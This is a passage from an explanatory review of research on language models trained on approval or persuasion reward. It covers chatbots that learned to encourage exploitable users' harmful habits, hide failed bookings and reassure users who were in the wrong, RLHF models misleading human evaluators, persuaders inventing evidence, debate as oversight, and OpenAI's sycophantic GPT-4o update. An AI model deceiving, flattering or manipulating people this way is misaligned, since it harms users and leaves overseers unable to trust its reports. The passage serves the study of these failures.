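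### Two users in a hundred

Real users of a therapy chatbot would not all reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues mixed exploitable users, who gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, with users who did not. Each conversation now came with notes on the user, which described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and everyone else as independent.

When 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else normal advice. It treated the exploitable users about as badly as when they were a much larger share of users.

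A small calculation shows why the share matters so little when the chatbot can tell users apart. Suppose bad advice earns 3 points more than good advice from an exploitable user, and 2 points less from anyone else. A chatbot that knows which user it has can collect the extra 3 points from the exploitable 2% and lose nothing elsewhere. A chatbot that can't tell them apart has to consider the average. Giving everyone bad advice would change its reward by

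0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 2 = −1.9

points per conversation, so good advice for everyone would pay better. With these numbers, bad advice for everyone pays only if more than 40% of users are exploitable.

In a summary of their work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of exploitable users in the training data matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training text is about Paris. If this is right, a service with millions of users could supply enough examples even if very few users were exploitable.

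The chatbot could learn whom to target from a cue that correlated with the ratings, even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a further test, half the users were exploitable, and the notes distinguished them only by favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes called people gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

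Targeting became less precise when the notes and opening messages were the same for both groups, so that only the rest of the conversation could reveal which users were exploitable. The chatbot then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The model rarely mentioned ratings or exploiting anyone. Usually it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, even when this meant ignoring the facts. When told in the notes that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, the model still recommended it and wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". This looks more like the trained habits Turner describes than a deliberate pursuit of approval. The evidence is weak, however, because a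 model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and the instructions pressed the model hard to justify itself.

### Safeguards that helped or backfired

The first safeguard, mixing ordinary safety data into the training, did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the total. In the therapy setting, it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot appeared to have become safer than it had.

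These tests were poor at detecting the problem. Even chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of the users were exploitable, there was no difference. The behaviour will not appear in a test that includes no users with the cue that triggers it.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked well everywhere, and filtering failed in two ways.

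In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot became harmful even though the filter caught most of the harmful replies. By the end of the therapy training, the filter was removing nearly all conversations. Among the conversations that passed, slightly indulgent replies had earned better ratings than firmer ones, and the model seems to have generalised this pattern to extreme cases. Such generalisation makes it harder to fix the problem by removing bad examples.

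In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler behaviour, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and had been instructed that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. A user would soon discover a missing ticket, but might never realise that the chatbot had put them off a trip because of a software error.

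### How realistic were the users?

No real person rated any of these conversations. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as the tool that always fails and the risky choices that always turn out pleasant. They set out to show that manipulation can emerge, and did not try to estimate how often it does.

The main defence of using simulated users is the 2% result. If a small minority is enough, the simulated users only have to resemble some people, not most, and a few real users plausibly do give a thumbs up to advice that harms them. But those few must also be recognisable. The simulated users came with notes written to distinguish those who would reward bad advice from those who wouldn't, whereas a real person's willingness to reward it may vary with their mood or the topic, without any clear sign.

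The experiments also provide little evidence about slow manipulation, such as building trust over weeks, because most conversations had only one or two rated replies. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the chatbots did not become noticeably more harmful.

### When the model can't tell who wants flattery

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users don't reveal what they want. They used RLVER, an existing system for training empathetic chatbots. A language model plays a user with a personal problem, and the chatbot's reward depends on how the user feels at the end of the conversation. In 24.6% of RLVER's standard set of 500 user profiles, the user privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. The chatbot has no access to this information.

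A chatbot can earn reward from these validation-seekers in two ways. With targeting, it reassures them and stays frank with everyone else. With a threshold shift, it becomes readier to reassure every user because it can't tell which ones want reassurance.

Zhang and colleagues tested which happens by training ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They varied only the share of validation-seekers, using 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%. They then gave each copy 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and didn't mention any fault of theirs.

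Two AI judges from different model families, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, labelled the replies. Qwen3.6 had also played the users in training, so Gemma 4 served as a check on its labels. Two people also labelled 150 replies, and where they agreed with each other, both AI judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure at 34–36%. For every 10 percentage points added to the validation-seekers' share, the figure rose by 3.1 percentage points according to Qwen3.6 and 4.4 according to Gemma 4. The chatbot also became more likely to endorse people who had done nothing wrong. The second row below is calculated from the trends that Zhang and colleagues report.

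| | Endorses posters not at fault | Endorses posters at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61% | 34% |
| After training with 50% validation-seekers | about 79% | about 50% |

The chatbot became more likely to tell people they had done nothing wrong, whether or not they were at fault. For people who were at fault, the chance rose from one in three to about one in two. The gap between the columns hardly changes, so the chatbot had not become worse at distinguishing people who were at fault from people who weren't.

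Asking for honesty didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues added requests such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" to the posts. Across the six runs with shares of 24.6% or 50%, training raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11.1 points with such a request and by 12.7 without one. They estimate that the request blocked 13% of the rise, with a margin of error from zero to about a third. Even before this training, the request had little effect, lowering the original model's endorsement rate by less than 4 points.

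A chatbot that learned to reassure people from users who wanted validation can also harm users without that weakness, by reassuring them when they ask for the truth. Looking only for exploitation of the user in the conversation would miss this kind of harm.

### Why stating the goal changes the result

Zhang and colleagues then trained other copies with each user's goal stated in words, keeping the share of validation-seekers at 24.6%. These copies mostly matched their endorsements to the stated goal. When that goal was validation, they endorsed at least 96% of posters, whether or not the poster was at fault. With other stated goals, they endorsed at-fault posters less often than the original model had, by 5 to 31 percentage points as measured with Qwen3.6.

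The earlier calculation about bad advice explains the switch. When the goal is hidden, training responds to the average of what users reward. This agrees with the covariance result, which applies to each prompt separately.

The averaging was visible during training. A classifier reading users' opening messages identified their goals only slightly better than chance (63% against 50%). Even among users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour or analyse the problem, endorsement rose from 71% to 92%. Replies that challenged the user were rare in training, so the reward could rarely reinforce them.

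It is less clear how obvious a cue has to be for a model to learn whom to target. A favourite colour was enough for Williams and colleagues, but when Zhang and colleagues marked users who sought validation with a meaningless tag, the model didn't learn to target them. They tried this only once, and the run differed from the others in another way, so the results may not conflict.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The share of validation-seekers still mattered when they compared models that had moved equally far from the base policy, and when the reward came from a judge rating the whole conversation without access to the user's goal or emotion score. However, that judge could read the user's reactions, which probably revealed whether the user liked what they heard.

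The size of the effect is uncertain. In the tests with honesty requests, two runs with 24.6% validation-seekers raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 13.4 and 6.4 points, while one run with 50% raised it by 10.6. A second model, Llama 3.1, also showed the effect, but endorsement rose by 6 points in one copy trained without any validation-seekers, so something else contributed there.

Zhang and colleagues also tested empathetic chatbots that other developers had released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable chatbots endorsed them more often than their base models did. Kardia-R1 showed the largest increase, from 30% to 64%. But these chatbots differed from their base models in many ways, and the effect was clear in only one of the two chatbots where Zhang and colleagues had predicted it.

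They recommend checking the mix of users, or adding users who reward being challenged. They also tried penalties on endorsement that were similar, but not identical, to the correction Shapira and colleagues derived. The results varied so much between runs that they don't recommend any of the penalties they tried.

### Wrong answers that people accept

The chatbots in both of these projects learned from simulated users. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models trained on approval also mislead real people. They used two tasks:

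- **Reading questions.** A model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One version trained on a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem, and earned reward if the program passed the two easiest of the available tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

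Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people experienced in reading and writing work to judge the answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
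|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often people approved the output | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' work after RLHF, although its accuracy barely improved. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the tests people thought of. One of its programs passed all the evaluator's tests but failed 73% of the full set of tests.

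People seemed to try at least as hard after the model's RLHF training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

People judged the answers poorly partly because they had too little time. A passage had about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so even a careful person would have to rely on the model's argument to some extent. The 58.5% error rate suggests that people relied on it too much, since they would have made fewer errors by guessing at random. But Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as rejecting the answer, which may have inflated the error rate.

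Models trained with actual correctness as the reward became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The training method was the same, which suggests that the reward was the source of the problem.

### What happened when others repaired the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of answering correctly. Carroll had also worked on the experiments with simulated therapy and booking. All three accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

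They found two main problems. First, the code cut each passage down to a few hundred tokens, and according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. A reader who answered all the answerable questions correctly and guessed the rest would average only about 57%. Second, the reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was true.

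To see why this matters, let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the chance that the judge approves a correct answer, and b the chance that it approves a wrong one. Average approval is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

A model can raise its overall approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Cutting the passages kept the share of right answers close to half. Hiding the passages from the reward model brought the approval rates for right and wrong answers closer together, and if those rates were equal, being right more often would not increase approval. With half the answers right, raising the approval rate for wrong answers from 46.7% to 70.2% would increase overall approval by almost 12 points, not far from the 9.4 points that Wen and colleagues measured with the general reward.

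Chandna and colleagues fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50% while the reward rose.

The missing text alone can't explain what Chandna and colleagues call reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls. In another test, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking did not return. The change of model or the new prompts must have mattered too, but the researchers didn't test these separately.

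They also didn't repeat the study with people, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers are more convincing than they were before training. Measuring accuracy can't settle this, because a model can be right more often and still argue better for its remaining mistakes. They didn't re-run the task-specific reward model or the programming task either. The code for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain most of the effect there.

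Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's flaws were deliberate, meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that they never rewarded the models for deceiving the evaluators. They added that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem.

The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since raters often can't check everything and an appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. It is less convincing about the cut passages, because the paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention that the model usually lacked the text it needed. The findings about people still hold for those particular models, but they are poor evidence of what RLHF does when a model can find the right answer.

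*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language on a benchmark called Marketplace, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### When honesty pays less

Models trained on approval exploited people's weaknesses when the reward favoured doing so and the models either could not succeed honestly or earned less reward that way. They could not succeed honestly with the failed bookings and most of the reading questions, and honesty earned less reward with the exploitable therapy users and the validation-seekers. Changing these conditions changed the results, even though the systems were still being trained for higher reward.

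This supports the conditional form of the argument from reward maximisation, and the view that the training set-up determines whether the condition holds. But training prevents lying only if honesty earns more reward than lying in each kind of situation, not just on average. If the booking tool worked nine times out of ten, the chatbot could earn most of its reward honestly and still learn to lie about the failed booking, because it can detect the failure and the user can't.

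## Systems rewarded for persuading: biases or information

A chatbot trained on approval can often get its reward by being useful, but a system rewarded for changing someone's mind gets the same reward whether or not the person was right to change it. This is the closest thing outside games to facing an opponent, although people sometimes benefit from being persuaded. Such a system could learn to rely on facts, on falsehoods that people can't check, or on biases in how people weigh what they read.

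### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of people who had no such conversation.

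Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion training. They trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This second method is best-of-N selection with a change of opinion, instead of approval, as the reward.

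Imitation added only 0.26 points, which chance could explain. Selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two open Llama models. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selecting among them to matter. The table compares these gains with those from other changes.

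| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Selecting replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, and not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

One sentence of instructions therefore did about as much as selecting replies by reward. The small gain from personal information suggests that these systems weren't succeeding by finding weaknesses specific to each person, though they could still have been using weaknesses that most people share.

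### What the persuasive replies contained

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different instructions, several of them based on psychological theories of persuasion. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, did worse than just telling the models to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

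Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions in the three experiments.

The number of claims explains less of what the reward added. Selecting replies raised the number of claims in the open models' conversations by only 1.15. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The number of points per claim may be higher for these models, but most of the gain probably came from some other feature of the chosen replies, which the analysis doesn't identify.

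Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Fact-checking software, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. Selection lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive. The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more than selection did. With that instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

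Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction, training and personal information would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition produced 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combination would therefore make about three times as many accurate claims as the average condition and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones.

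The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use invented information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion either, once they controlled for the total number of claims.

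### Does a flood of claims exploit a bias?

We can apply the test for exploitation to an imagined listener who reasons well but cannot look anything up. True and relevant claims should change this listener's mind, and so should plausible false ones, since the listener can't tell them apart. Both would therefore earn the persuader reward even though the listener has no biases. The weakness that lets the false claims succeed is a lack of information.

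Suppose a chatbot can produce 37 plausible points for either side of any question. The number of points is then no evidence of which side is right, although their content might be. A careful listener would allow for this, and would also assume that a persuader leaves out whatever doesn't help its case. Someone who takes a long list as a sign of a strong case is making a predictable error, and a system that pads its list to benefit from that error is exploiting a bias.

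*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that bear on this question but do not settle it. Models with no special persuasion training, instructed only to provide information, beat champion debaters by 4.6 points on the same kind of scale. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had studied the AI's methods.

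The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Careful people who can't check the claims would be expected to respond the same way, so this isn't evidence of bias. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write that people may treat the number of arguments as a cue to how strong a case is. But each claim may also persuade a little on its own merits, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to the listener. Their data can't separate these explanations.

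Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster than considered ones. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had kept 14% of its original size and the human persuaders' effect only 5%, which counts slightly against the cue as an explanation. Both remaining effects were small, at 1.9 points for the AI and 0.4 for the human persuaders.

The last of these experiments also partly addresses the objection that laboratory choices cost people nothing, because participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. But £1 is a small amount, and giving to charity isn't necessarily a mistake.

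On this evidence, dense argument persuades people mainly by giving them information they cannot check. It may also exploit a tendency to judge a case by its number of arguments, but nobody has shown that it does. To find out, researchers could lengthen a message by restating the same points in different words. Restatements would not further persuade a careful listener, so any extra persuasion would come from the bias.

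### Persuading someone who makes no mistakes

Economists have a theory of how much a persuader can influence a listener who has no biases. Suppose 20 of every 100 used cars are good, and a buyer will take a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without an inspection, the buyer takes none. With a perfect inspection, the seller sells the 20 good cars, but the seller can sell more by committing in advance to a lenient inspection that passes every good car and a quarter of the 80 bad ones. Forty cars then pass, half of them good, so the buyer takes all 40.

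The buyer knows exactly how lenient the inspection is and draws the right conclusion from its result. The seller has still doubled sales by choosing what information the inspection produces. Like the moderate bluff in poker, this is profitable without exploiting the other side, although the buyer gains nothing from the inspection. Economists call it Bayesian persuasion because the buyer updates beliefs using Bayes' rule.

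Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to set up reinforcement learning for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model argued for claims taken from debate websites and similar sources. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the listener and rated its position on a seven-point scale from strongly oppose to strongly support. The persuader's reward was how far the listener's position moved towards the claim.

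Training raised the average shift over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points. That is close to the 0.42 of the larger Llama-3.1-8B but far below the 1.27 of DeepSeek-R1, neither of which had this training. The trained model also improved against two listeners that were not used in training, so it had not just learned one listener's quirks. In a separate analysis of untrained models, the most common tactics were using evidence, appealing to credibility and describing a claim's impact.

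The choice of listener mattered more than the training did. Before training, the small persuader moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.21 points and Mistral-7B by 1.34, a gap several times larger than what training added with either model. Cheng and You accept that their listeners aren't the fully rational ones the theory assumes. Unlike the car seller, the persuader also didn't commit to a rule before writing its arguments, so a higher score doesn't mean it had learned the best design.

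People took part only as observers, with 45 reading transcripts and judging whether the simulated listener had changed its position in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. This checks whether the listener looks plausible, but it can't show whether the same arguments would persuade the readers. The training can't identify a human bias either, since the persuader may be exploiting quirks of the language model that simulates the listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a newer training method that rewards each step of a conversation according to the listener's estimated belief. This method beat training on the final result alone, but it also used simulated listeners.

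### When the listener is stubborn

The same kind of training can produce a much less honest persuader. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models as prosecutors in cases from the London court records that Cheng and colleagues had used. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to spot. A larger model played the juror and output its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability over three rounds, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

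A neutral version of the juror started at 50% and a stubborn version at 10%. After 100 training steps, both prosecutors raised the stubborn juror's figure by 86 percentage points on average, to about 96%. With an average that high, the strength of the evidence could have made little difference. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutor trained against the neutral juror invented evidence in 73% of cases, and the one trained against the stubborn juror did so in nearly all of them. The models also invented claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

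Wei and colleagues then examined which of 42 tactics were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, controlling for differences between cases, prompts and models. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its mind had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes, so the reward favoured persuasive tactics whether or not they were honest, and training could settle on whichever were easiest to find.

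Some of the inventions were deliberate, in that the model could identify them as false when asked, but others were not. As training went on, the inventions became more blatant, but the model became worse at recognising them. This fits Turner's view that training builds habits, which a system need not understand. It may also explain why teaching the models to detect inventions did not reliably make them more honest. Combining a list of acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics worked best.

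Pressure is the clearest case of exploitation here. A line such as "I urge you to update your belief" contains no evidence, so it should not affect a juror who weighs only evidence. It did work on a juror, but that juror was a language model, and a human juror might find the line irritating.

### Adding an opponent

In debate training, two copies of a model defend different answers to the same question, and each earns reward when a judge believes it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares this with training a lone persuader, called a consultant, which has no opponent to object to its arguments.

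The questions were about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. The debaters and the consultant were small Llama models, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on people's past judgements. The consultant had to defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

Both kinds of training made the models more convincing. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge believed the consultant 50% of the time, up from 36%. Debate training also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but accuracy showed no clear trend with consultant training.

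After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that figure varied a lot. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of what it quoted repeated its first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an unmodified GPT-4o as judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

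A small calculation shows how an opponent can make a trick less useful. Suppose the argument for the right answer has evidence that gives it a strength of 1, and the argument for the wrong answer has no evidence and a strength of 0. A judge who hears only one argument accepts its answer with probability σ(strength − 0.5), where σ is the logistic function used earlier for raters' preferences. A judge who hears both picks the right answer with probability σ(strength of the right answer's argument − strength of the wrong answer's argument). Now suppose the models learn a trick, such as a confident tone, that adds 2 to the strength of any argument.

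| | Lone persuader: judge accepts a right answer | Lone persuader: judge accepts a wrong answer | Lone persuader: judge's accuracy | Debate: judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the trick | 62% | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| Everyone uses the trick | 92% | 82% | 55% | 73% |

A lone persuader gains a great deal from a trick that exploits the judge's biases, and the judge becomes less accurate. In a debate, the trick helps both sides equally and cancels out, so a debater needs better evidence to get ahead. But a debater who alone gave up the trick would be at a disadvantage, so training won't discourage it unless the opponent can expose it.

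Letting debaters expose each other's tricks seems to have made little difference in this experiment. Averaged over training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The judge was also just as accurate in single-round debates, where nobody could reply, as in longer ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the judge compare two sides. The two sides' tricks don't cancel out if they work better for wrong answers than for right ones. For instance, a debater might make a false argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw in the time available.

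Later tests have been encouraging but mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title from an experiment with human judges, which is a reason not to treat a weak model as a stand-in for a person. It also cites a study in which reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another study it cites, debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback.

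In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged disputed claims correctly 70.1% of the time after reading a debate. Language models playing people with similar beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate gives a weak judge better reward labels. It cites earlier work in which every oversight method tested, including debate, became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

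### Competing for an audience

Competition does not always have this effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to produce the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Both methods train the model to imitate winners, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning but still selects for what the audience rewards.

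El and Zou summarise their results as trade-offs, such as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These two figures come from different training methods, and the election summary also mixes two models. The table uses only text-feedback results. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons with the original.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in points | Share of messages with false or misleading claims |
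|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six rows, although the models were told to stay truthful. The increases are small in absolute terms. For Llama's sales pitches, the 14% rise means about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024.

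Unless the automatic check missed most of the deception, these messages won mainly for some other reason, such as their style. If every misleading pitch from the trained Llama model had won its comparison, instead of half of them, that would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives 2.4 of the 7.5 points.

El and Zou tested one of these results by asking people which product description would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to the simulated figure. They were not spending money, and the test doesn't show whether the false claims helped. The rise in deception depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they gave its members an age, sex and income instead of a life story, election disinformation did not increase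 on average. El and Zou add that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims.

The two competitors in this experiment were selling the same product or promoting the same candidate. Neither had any reason to point out the other's false claims, and the audience could not check them. Two debaters defending different answers do have a reason to point out each other's false claims, though the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained did little of this.

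### Information, deception or a bias?

In these experiments, rewarded persuaders used information when they had plenty of it and it worked. They deceived more when the listener was hard to persuade and no part of the reward depended on the truth. The stubborn juror had a fixed list of evidence to hear and needed a lot of persuading, so a prosecutor limited to the facts would often have failed. Checkable quotations were not enough to keep a persuader informative. The consultant quoted from the same stories as the debater, but still came to rely on repeating a few quotations. Having an opponent who gained from the other side's weak arguments helped.

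None of these studies isolates a named cognitive bias as the route to reward. The closest evidence concerns anchoring, the habit of judging a quantity by adjusting from a starting number, which Wei and colleagues found among the tactics linked to larger changes in belief. However, they classed it as acceptable, the link is only a correlation, and the juror was a language model. In people, the best candidate is counting arguments, but this is only one of several explanations. To show that a system had learned to exploit anchoring, researchers would need to train it on real people's reactions, then have some listeners write down their own estimate before the conversation. If the system's advantage disappeared with those listeners while the facts stayed the same, the bias would be the likely cause.

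## Products that learn from user reactions

Some companies train chatbots on the reactions of real users. Studying these products avoids weaknesses in two earlier experiments. Williams and colleagues simulated the users, and Wen and colleagues used a training set-up that gave a different result once it was fixed. But products rarely have a proper control group, and their makers publish only part of what they know. It is much easier to find a product that flatters people, or keeps them scrolling, than to show that reward training made it do so.

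### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened its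 influence.

For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 2 higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If the extra thumbs-up signal has weight w, flattery changes the total reward by 2w − 1. The last column uses the earlier formula for the best policy, with k = 1 and a base policy that flatters in 30% of its answers.

| Weight of the thumbs-up signal | Reward for flattery, compared with frankness | Share of answers that flatter |
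|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 14% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | +1 | 54% |

The primary signal opposes flattery just as strongly in every row. Developers could add the new signal for good reasons, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and still end up rewarding flattery. (The numbers are only an illustration, as OpenAI did not give its real weights.)

The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

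OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem for different reasons. The automated behaviour tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, so they would not reveal a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the small group who tried the update liked it. That test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures it.

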